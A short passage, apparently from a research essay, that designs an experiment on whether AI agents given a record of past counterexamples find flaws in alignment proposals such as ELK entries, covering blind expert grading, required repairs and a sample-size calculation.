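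The experiment should measure more than whether agents find flaws. Some of the proposals should be ones that experts have examined closely without finding a fault, because an agent with a long list of counterexamples might reject everything. Experts would have to grade the answers without knowing which group they came from, since an answer that differs from the published flaw could still be right. They could grade by the ELK report's rules for a good case. The agents should also have to propose a repair, because Liu and colleagues' agents started faster with the record but sometimes stayed too close to it.

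If agents find 40% of the flaws without the record and 60% with it, each group would need about 95 separate proposals for the experiment to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level. Repeated runs on the same proposal don't count toward the 95, but giving every group the same proposals would reduce the number needed. The ELK contest had plenty of entries, but they are old and ARC never published them as a set. Recent proposals with well-documented flaws are much scarcer, so the experimenters may first have to write down more of the failures that researchers now keep to themselves.
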